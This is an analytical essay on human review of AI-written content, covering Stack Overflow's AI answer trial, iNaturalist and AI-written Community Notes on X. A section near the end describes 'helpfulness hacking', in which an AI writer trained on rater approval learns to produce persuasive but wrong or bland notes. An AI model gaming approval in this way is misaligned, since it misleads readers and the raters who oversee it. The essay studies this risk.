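Requiring several reviewers to approve each answer multiplies the work. If each answer needs three checks, 60 volunteers who each do five checks a day can do 300 in total, enough for 100 answers. Stack Overflow received about 1,200 questions a day when DevClass reported on the trial. Checking one AI answer per question three times would have taken 720 people, each doing five checks a day.

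A site can save some of this time by stopping as soon as the outcome is certain. When two out of three reviewers must approve, the third doesn't matter if the first two agree. When all three must approve, one rejection settles the matter. Neither shortcut changes which answers pass. The table shows what the 60 volunteers could do with early stopping if half of the AI's answers are right:

| Approvals required | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Average reviews per answer | Right answers published per day | Wrong answers published per day |
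|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 30% | 1.0 | 135 | 45 |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 22% | 2.3 | 63 | 14 |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 3% | 2.05 | 53 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% | 3.5 | 39 | 1 |

Early stopping helps most under the unanimity rule, because reviewers reject most wrong answers at the first or second check. Early stopping lets the volunteers settle about 146 answers a day under this rule, instead of 100.

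Requiring four approvals out of five saves many right answers that unanimity would throw away, but the volunteers then publish fewer right answers a day. Unanimity makes better use of their time when the site has far more unanswered questions than it can handle, since the AI can easily answer a different question instead. But unanimity throws away a quarter of the right answers, which is much worse when each question matters, as it would for a patient waiting for advice.

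Stopping reviews early is only safe if rejections can also end the process. Suppose a site publishes an answer as soon as approvals outnumber rejections by three, and otherwise keeps asking for reviews. A wrong answer then has an 8% chance of eventually being published, compared with 3% when three people decide, because the longer it stays open, the more likely it is to get a run of lenient reviewers. If the required lead is only one, the chance is 43%.

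### Answers that never reach the threshold

When reviewers choose which answers to check, an answer can easily get one or two approvals and then no further attention. If 1,000 private answers are waiting and volunteers spread 300 checks over them at random, only about four answers will get three or more checks. The same 300 checks could settle 100 answers if each of those answers got three.

A site can avoid this by first showing reviewers the answers that need only one more vote, or by letting the AI write new answers only when old ones have left the queue. Stack Overflow controlled how many answers its AI wrote, so it could have matched that number to the number of available reviewers. But if the site shows everyone the same few answers, it may not reach the people who know each subject, so it should also show reviewers answers on topics they have written about.

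The site must also decide what to do with an answer that is still waiting after, say, 30 days. Deleting it clears the queue but leaves the question unanswered. Publishing it anyway would defeat the purpose of review. Requiring fewer approvals for old answers would be nearly as bad, because the answers that wait longest are probably the ones few people can check.

Leaving unsettled answers out of a report can also make a trial look more successful than it was. If 1,000 answers await review, 100 get a verdict and 60 are published, a report on the 60 could show high accuracy even though the AI helped with only 6% of the questions. A fair report would give the number of answers generated, approved, rejected and never settled, and the time each group took.

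Reviewers in the trial could edit an answer as well as vote on it, and the AI's long answers often needed cutting. If someone rewrites an answer after two approvals, the third reviewer approves a different text from the one the first two read. Resetting the approvals after every substantial edit fixes this but requires more reviews.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. That is unlikely with AI answers, because a wrong answer that convinces one reviewer will often convince others.

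Suppose that 90% of reviewers approve a fifth of wrong answers because they are convincing, and only 15% approve the rest. The average reviewer then approves 30% of wrong answers. Requiring unanimous approval from three reviewers would let through 15% of wrong answers, almost all of them convincing ones, instead of the 3% expected if all wrong answers were equally convincing. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would help little. A majority vote can miss more errors than one reviewer does, as in the blood-cell experiments.

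Reviewers who can see earlier votes are more likely to make the same mistakes. If a reviewer who sees earlier approvals follows them half the time, requiring three approvals lets through 13% of wrong answers, even if none of the answers is especially convincing. A site can prevent this by hiding the score until a person has voted, but it should still show specific objections. If one reviewer has run the code and found that it fails, the others should know, because they can check that for themselves.

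Little measured evidence exists on how well Stack Overflow's reviewers agree. Stack Overflow's *A look under the hood* (2025) describes how the company asked 1,000 people who review questions to rate the quality of some examples. Only 152 finished, and their ratings agreed poorly. Reviewers might agree more about AI answers, because whether an answer works is less a matter of taste than whether a question is well written. Voting can also still be useful when agreement is poor, because votes can average out random mistakes. Disagreement is a bigger problem when reviewers apply different standards, because the result then depends on who votes.

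Volunteer reviewers choose whether to take part, so people who like the idea of AI answers may review a lot of them, while people who dislike it may stay away or reject everything. One remedy is to assign answers to reviewers, but volunteers can ignore an assignment. Another is to count approval only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other, as Community Notes does. Some Stack Exchange users also worried about the robo-reviewers whom review audits are meant to catch.

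### Could reviewers just write the answer?

Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, banned AI answers from its community in January 2023. Its *Want to help others?* (2023) argues that the answers were often wrong in ways only an expert could detect, and that experts "wouldn't need AI to have written that answer". Several Stack Exchange users made the same objection to the trial.

Having experts review AI answers saves time only if each check is quick. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to write a good answer, and the site publishes an AI answer when two out of three reviewers approve it. If half of the AI's answers are right, the site needs about 3.9 checks per published answer, including checks on answers it rejects, so each check must take less than about five minutes to save time. If 90% are right, the site needs about 2.5 checks per published answer, and each can take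 up to eight minutes.

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have written. Someone who doesn't know how to fix a fault on a Raspberry Pi can easily try a suggested command and see whether it works. One user in the discussion pointed out that testing a solution is often easier than finding one. Another replied that this doesn't apply to "why" questions, where a made-up explanation may sound plausible and there is nothing to run. A command can also fix the visible fault while creating a security hole that the person testing it won't notice.

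So the objection is weak for answers that can be tested quickly and reliably, but strong for explanations and advice. A site that uses threshold verification could start with testable answers. It could also ask the person who posted the question to test the answer, since they have the actual problem. This wouldn't have worked well in the trial, because people who asked old questions may have left the site or already solved the problem.

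### Volunteers who would rather not

Stack Overflow's *Community Products reflections and looking ahead* (2024) reports that people in the company's user research were excited about combining AI with community verification and hoped for more reliable technical content. But people who want verified answers may well not want to volunteer to check them, even when checking an answer is quicker than writing one.

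A few critics of the trial explained why they wouldn't review AI answers. One enjoyed checking other people's answers as a form of teaching, but didn't want to do unpaid work on answers from a machine. People who write answers earn reputation points, but Answer Bot owned the AI answers so that nobody earned points from them. Giving reviewers points for each verification would attract more reviewers, but would also reward people for clicking without reading.

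Volunteers will review drafts before publication in some settings. In the Staging Ground, a separate area of Stack Overflow, experienced users help newcomers improve their questions before posting them. Stack Overflow's *Community Products Roadmap Update, January 2025* (2025) credits the Staging Ground with raising the share of successful questions from 35% to 71%. Part of the increase could be because people who wait for advice and act on it are more motivated than average. Still, the example suggests that reviewing before publication doesn't in itself put volunteers off. They may find it more rewarding to help a person who learns from the feedback than a bot.

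Stack Overflow ran two experiments in which an AI tool gave newcomers feedback on their draft questions. According to *Staging Ground Question Assistant* (2025), neither approval rates nor average review times improved significantly, but 12% more of the questions that stayed open received an answer or a score of at least two.

Volunteers' willingness also depends on how they feel about the company. Scholtz and colleagues analysed reactions to four of its posts about AI and its 2025 developer survey. Of the influential comments about credit for contributors' work, 98% were negative. People who comment on such posts are probably angrier than most users, but they include many of the experienced contributors a verification scheme would rely on. Moderators went on strike from June to August 2023 after the company overturned a ban on AI-generated content. During the strike, users closed fewer questions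 and reports of problem posts piled up. Unlike paid reviewers, volunteers lose no wages when they strike.

The number of possible reviewers may also be shrinking. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months. Those with a high reputation withdrew at an accelerating rate. Monthly questions have also fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch, so there may still be enough reviewers for the remaining questions. But if experts leave first, difficult answers will be harder to verify, even if the number of reviewers per question stays the same.

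### Species identification on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist, people post photographs or recordings of wild plants and animals, and others help identify them. Software often suggests a species, which the person posting can accept. The site marks an observation as "Research Grade" when it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species. The observation also needs basic details such as a date and place.

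This rule gives disagreement more weight than a simple majority does. Two matching identifications are enough if nobody objects, but the site requires three after one objection and five after two. At the approval rates used above, and if half the proposed answers are right, an answer with three approvals and one rejection has a 79% chance of being right, compared with 56% for an answer with two approvals and one rejection.

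However, the person who posts the observation counts as one of the two. That person may accept the software's suggestion without knowing the species, and a single other user can then confirm it. At the illustrative rates, that user's check would let through 30% of wrong suggestions. If the second user also relied on the software, there may be no independent check.

One contributor to the forum thread *What would make AI on iNaturalist tolerable to you?* worries about this kind of shared influence, and calls generative AI an "automated super-influencer of uncertain skill level". The contributor says that a few enthusiasts do much of the work of keeping the data accurate. They propose a form of risk-based routing, in which AI marks the observations that most need expert attention so that beginners can handle the easy ones. They would also hide the AI's comments unless someone asks for them.

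Agreement between users doesn't measure how accurate their identifications are. To measure accuracy, experts would have to re-identify a random sample of Research Grade observations without seeing the existing names. Rare species would need a separate sample.

Threshold verification suits iNaturalist better than it suited Answer Assistant because many identifications are quick to check. If an experienced birdwatcher needs ten seconds to recognise a robin, three checks take half a minute, whereas three ten-minute checks of a technical answer take half an hour.

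iNaturalist also handles unsettled cases differently. An observation that lacks agreement stays visible with the label "Needs ID", so anyone can still see it and add an identification. Stack Exchange hid its AI answers until they passed, which protected readers from wrong advice but also kept most of the people who might have tested an answer from seeing it. A visible label works well for a photograph of an uncertain beetle. It would be riskier for an answer about electrical wiring, because someone in a hurry may follow the instructions and ignore the label.

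## Community Notes: AI writers and human raters

Community Notes on X also uses threshold verification, but on a far larger scale than Stack Exchange's trial. X shows a volunteer's note about a misleading post to everyone only after other volunteers have rated it helpful.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes, which all enter the same pool, but only people rate them. They argue that readers trust a note because of who judged it, not who wrote it, so AI can do the research and drafting without damaging that trust.

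X began accepting AI-written notes in July 2025, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. AI could now write far more notes than before, but people still had to rate them all. Li and colleagues had listed overloaded raters among the main risks.

### How the model scores a note

A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. Community Notes instead uses *bridging*, which counts approval only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. It does this with a statistical model. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

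r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is how inclined raters are, on average, to find notes helpful.
- i_u is how much more generous than average this rater is. Approval from someone who likes nearly every note therefore counts for little.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is how helpful raters find the note once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

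The model has no information about raters' politics and infers their viewpoints from who agreed with whom in the past. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), these viewpoints closely match the political left and right.

X's main scoring model shows a note only if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). The note must also pass other checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Its status can change until two weeks after it is written.

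An invented example shows how a popular note can fail. Suppose μ + i_u is 0.2 for every rater, left-leaning raters have an f_u of −1 and right-leaning raters have an f_u of 1. Of 100 raters, 80 lean left and all find the note helpful, while 20 lean right and none do. To match these ratings, the model needs

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5, so the note fails both conditions even though 80% of raters like it. Another thousand approvals from the left would hardly change the result. A different note liked by 70% of each side would have i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, so it would pass despite having less support overall.

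Bridging screens out notes that only one side believes, but it doesn't test whether a note is true. It can reject an accurate correction because one side refuses to accept it, or approve a false one that convinces both.

### Nine imaginary ratings

A note with three ratings could look excellent by luck, so the model pulls every score towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as giving each note about nine extra ratings of no helpfulness. If k people rate a note, and their ratings exceed what the other terms predict by an average of r̄, then

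i_n = r̄ × k/(k + 9)

With the same baseline of 0.2 and equal support from both sides, a note needs the following approval to reach 0.40:

| Ratings | Share of raters who must find the note helpful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 64% |

With only eight ratings, even unanimous approval would not be enough.

The formula also has the side effect that a helpful rating can count against a note. When a very generous rater, whose expected rating is 0.7, finds a note helpful, this adds 0.3 to the note's total, but each new rating raises the total it needs by 0.40. A note just above the threshold could therefore drop below it after one more person rates it helpful.

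In November 2025 X added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can show notes with fewer ratings after the main model first evaluates them. Even so, X showed only 91,670 (about 11%) of the 857,256 notes that people and AI wrote between then and the end of August 2026.

Verdicts may also be slow because the model, after accounting for viewpoint, gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose estimating each rater's reliability, so that a note could reach a verdict with fewer ratings when they come from reliable raters.

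### Ratings from randomly chosen people

Raters normally choose which notes to rate, so an organised group can target one. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that X rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The person whose post the note corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status.

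X also shows notes to randomly chosen users to get more neutral ratings. It has begun to use these ratings as a check against manipulation. The check applies when a note that is about to appear gets a significantly lower score from the random raters.

This check helps against groups that promote bad notes, but not against groups that vote down good ones. Suppression seems to be the bigger problem. In Laprevotte's tests of X's current system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4.0% of their target notes shown.

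### The first seven months of AI notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026. It analysed 423,915 notes, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown to everyone | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
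| Ratings used per shown note | 304 | 908 |
| Share shown among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

X showed twice as large a share of AI notes as of human notes, and each AI note shown used a third as many ratings. The AI accounts also did better on divisive subjects such as politics, where X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

Part of the difference in ratings comes from AI notes attracting fewer ratings, about 55 each compared with 81 for human notes. This doesn't necessarily mean AI notes need less work from raters, because notes on widely seen posts get more ratings and people can keep rating a note after X starts showing it.

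Another difference is that AI may write notes only on posts it classifies as misleading, while humans used 17.6% of their notes to say that a post was not misleading. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if X had shown none of those notes, it would have shown only about 11% of the remaining human notes.

A bigger problem is that AI and people didn't write about the same posts. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have flagged as needing a note, while people can write about any post. Some of the AI's success may therefore come from writing notes on posts that readers already wanted corrected.

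### Why most notes get no verdict

About three-quarters of AI notes and four-fifths of human notes in the R Street data were still unresolved. Many had too few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, found that 54% of unresolved notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to appear.

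Yet the notes in the R Street study received 33.6 million ratings in total, an average of 79 each. If volunteers had spread them evenly, nearly every note would have had far more than ten. But volunteers rate the notes they come across, so notes on popular posts get hundreds of ratings and notes on obscure posts get almost none.

Waiting longer rarely helps unresolved notes reach a decision. Laprevotte identified 178,783 unresolved notes that would reach the main score threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of those at least 180 days old, 69% had received no ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

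Other notes have plenty of ratings but remain unresolved because their support is one-sided, and more ratings from the same side wouldn't change that. X does not mark them as unhelpful because raters from the other side might still approve them.

The success rate among notes with a verdict therefore covers only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human ones. It excludes notes that raters disagreed on and notes that too few people rated. R Street Institute nevertheless uses it to estimate that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would have appeared if enough people had rated them. This assumes that these notes are as good as those that received a verdict, but some raters may have skipped them because they saw no need for a note. If only 40% would have succeeded, about 2,800 more notes would have appeared.

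Writers can also improve this measure by deleting notes that are doing badly before they are rejected. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes together with rejected ones when they measure poor quality.

Laprevotte proposes a rule for showing more notes without collecting more ratings. It compares each note with notes that X has already judged, using eight measures of support and opposition from each side. A note passes if it matches or beats five notes X has shown on all eight measures, and if no rejected note matches or beats it on all eight. It must also have a minimum level of support and still pass after one more strongly negative rating.

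On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X showed. Randomly chosen raters who gave a clear verdict rated the added notes "helpful" 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X showed. But about a third of the notes that the rule would show before their status became final would fail it on later ratings. The rule would also make manipulation easier in one respect, since five accounts could get 17.7% of their targets shown instead of 4.0%.

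### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker avoided some of the problems of comparing notes on different posts by running their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence. Another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer skipped 36% of the posts it examined, mostly because they didn't seem misleading. It published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

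X showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.1%) than of the human ones (18.0%), the reverse of the R Street result. The human rate was also twice as high as in the R Street study, presumably because users had already asked for notes on these posts. This supports the idea that AI writers' high success rate comes partly from the posts they are allowed to work on.

The AI was also at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note whose ratings exceed expectations by 0.5 on average would score 0.43 after 51 ratings, which is enough for it to appear, but only 0.35 after 22, which is not.

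Li and Bakker dealt with this unequal exposure in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings rather than the notes' final status, using a statistical model that accounted for each rater's generosity and viewpoint. On the 0-to-1 scale, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The difference was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

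The other analysis recalculated the scores using only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes passed the threshold, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI's advantage was real but small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. X labels AI notes, so raters' opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings. Raters had also learned something from the first note before they judged the second. The test covered only one AI writer, which used models from 2025.

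Raters called AI notes unnecessary in 37% of the ratings that were less than fully positive, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI sometimes took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. The R Street study found the same weakness and counted 277,282 ratings that called an AI note unnecessary. At an assumed 90 seconds per rating, volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on these ratings.

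### Half the notes from one program

AI accounts wrote 13.9% of the notes that X showed in the seven months to March 2026. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company that owns X, report that the company's own program, Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes between 2 and 29 June 2026. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as other sources did. The program uses several accounts, so some of the eight accounts that Indicator counted may have belonged to it.

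The program saves ratings by filtering out most posts and drafts before raters see them. In June, its largest list contained 682,889 posts. A model that predicts which posts will get a successful note passed 17% of them. The program drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes to raters for 8,981, about 1.3% of the list. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 ended up with a shown note.

This reverses risk-based routing, because the screen sends people the notes most likely to be good. As with any screen, nobody sees what it wrongly discards. Before screening, the list included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written successful notes, and afterwards it included 55.8%.

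The program also checks the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes those that are likely to fail. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings when its confidence in that prediction is very high. This saves later raters from having to rate those notes, but gives a note's first few raters a lot of influence.

Because one program writes so many of the notes, its omissions affect the whole service. If it misses a language or a topic, volunteers have to notice the gap and fill it themselves. If it breaks down, X could lose half of its new notes overnight. The program has to follow the same admission rules and writing limits as other AI writers. Its owner has published the code, so outsiders can inspect it, but few of them could replace it quickly.

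### Fewer human writers, tired raters

AI notes could crowd out human ones. R Street Institute found no sign of this up to March 2026, as people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But AI wrote at most about an eighth of the notes in any of those months, so the finding is weak evidence about what happened once AI's share passed 40%.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a shown note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. They take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and decided not to write another. But some of those people might have written a note if the AI hadn't written one first.

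A rough calculation suggests that AI writers have crowded out some notes by people. For every 100 notes a day that X showed just before AI writers started, all by people, it showed 186 a year later, in September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of these, everyone else, including other AI accounts, wrote about 89, so the number of shown notes by people had fallen by more than a tenth. The calculation combines a share from June with a total from September, and changes in the news or in X's scoring could also explain the fall.

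Losing human writers could also mean fewer ratings. Laprevotte cites research finding that people whose first note appeared were far more likely to write again. If AI covers the easy posts first, fewer newcomers will have that success. Newcomers must rate notes before they can write any, so if writing becomes less attractive, fewer people may bother to rate.

There is little evidence on whether AI notes tire raters. In the R Street data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. But these medians exclude notes that never got a verdict, which is where a shortage of raters would show up first. Better measures would be how many ratings each volunteer gives per month and how many volunteers stop rating.

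The R Street Institute suggests adding AI raters whose votes count for less than people's. This would shorten the queue, but it would weaken the principle that people decide, and AI raters may share the AI writers' mistakes. Li and colleagues would rather use AI to help people judge, for example by having one AI argue against a note and another defend it. They also suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts. X already shows some notes about images and videos automatically wherever the same media appears, so one decision by raters can cover thousands of posts.

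### Drafts that raters help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which people and AI work on the same note. An experienced contributor requests a note and an AI drafts it. Others then rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the AI decides whether to write a new version.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026. Only 1.8% of versions reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. Posts had 1.8 versions on average, so the success rate per post could be about 3% at most.

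Feedback seems to improve the drafts. The final version scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. However, X more readily replaces drafts that have been rated unhelpful. Some of those drafts were probably unlucky in their first ratings, so their scores would have tended to rise even without revision.

The AI was most likely to use suggestions about sources, adopting 38% of them. It adopted only 1% of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. About 5% of all suggestions were objections to the use of AI.

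Too few people take part for the process to work well. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. Revising a note also loses raters faster than it attracts them. Each new version starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back for the second, a share that fell to 22% by the fifth.

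De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the evidence from earlier versions. When people rate two versions of a note, their ratings show how much the change improved it, and the model could use this to adjust the ratings of people who rated only the earlier version. The site could also notify earlier raters when a new version appears.

Collaborative Notes may still be worth keeping for posts that nobody else covers, since 76.5% of the posts involved had no other proposed note. But the people who rate them are mostly experienced contributors. About 83% could already write notes themselves, and rating a fourth draft leaves them less time for other notes.

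### Training AI on raters' approval

Li and colleagues also propose using the ratings to train AI writers, a method they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft. The system then combines these predictions into an expected score, i_n, and rewards the AI writer for high-scoring drafts. A draft that 75% of each side would like earns a higher reward than one that 95% of one side and 35% of the other would like, even if the 95% side has many more raters.

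The Community Writer already does something similar. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. For each post, the program takes up to three drafts from each model and uses a classifier to choose the best. Another model then predicts whether raters would approve the draft, and a further check compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Miller and colleagues don't report how much the extra training improved the notes.

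An AI that learns from approval may learn to please raters rather than inform them. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that raters could approve a persuasive note with a convincing list of sources even though it is wrong. Notes could also become bland, because avoiding anything either side might dislike is often the safest way to satisfy both. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high predicted scores. The check against recent failures does the opposite by discouraging the program from trying anything that resembles a note raters disliked.

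There is no good evidence yet on whether this is happening. In the field test, AI notes cited somewhat more credible sources than human notes did, but a note can misrepresent a good source. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published in 2024, before AI writers joined. The success rates for AI notes are all based on raters' opinions, so a false note that raters liked would count as a success.

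X could find out by having experts check a few hundred randomly chosen notes it has shown, without telling them which AI wrote. Repeating the check after each round of training would show whether accuracy had improved along with approval.
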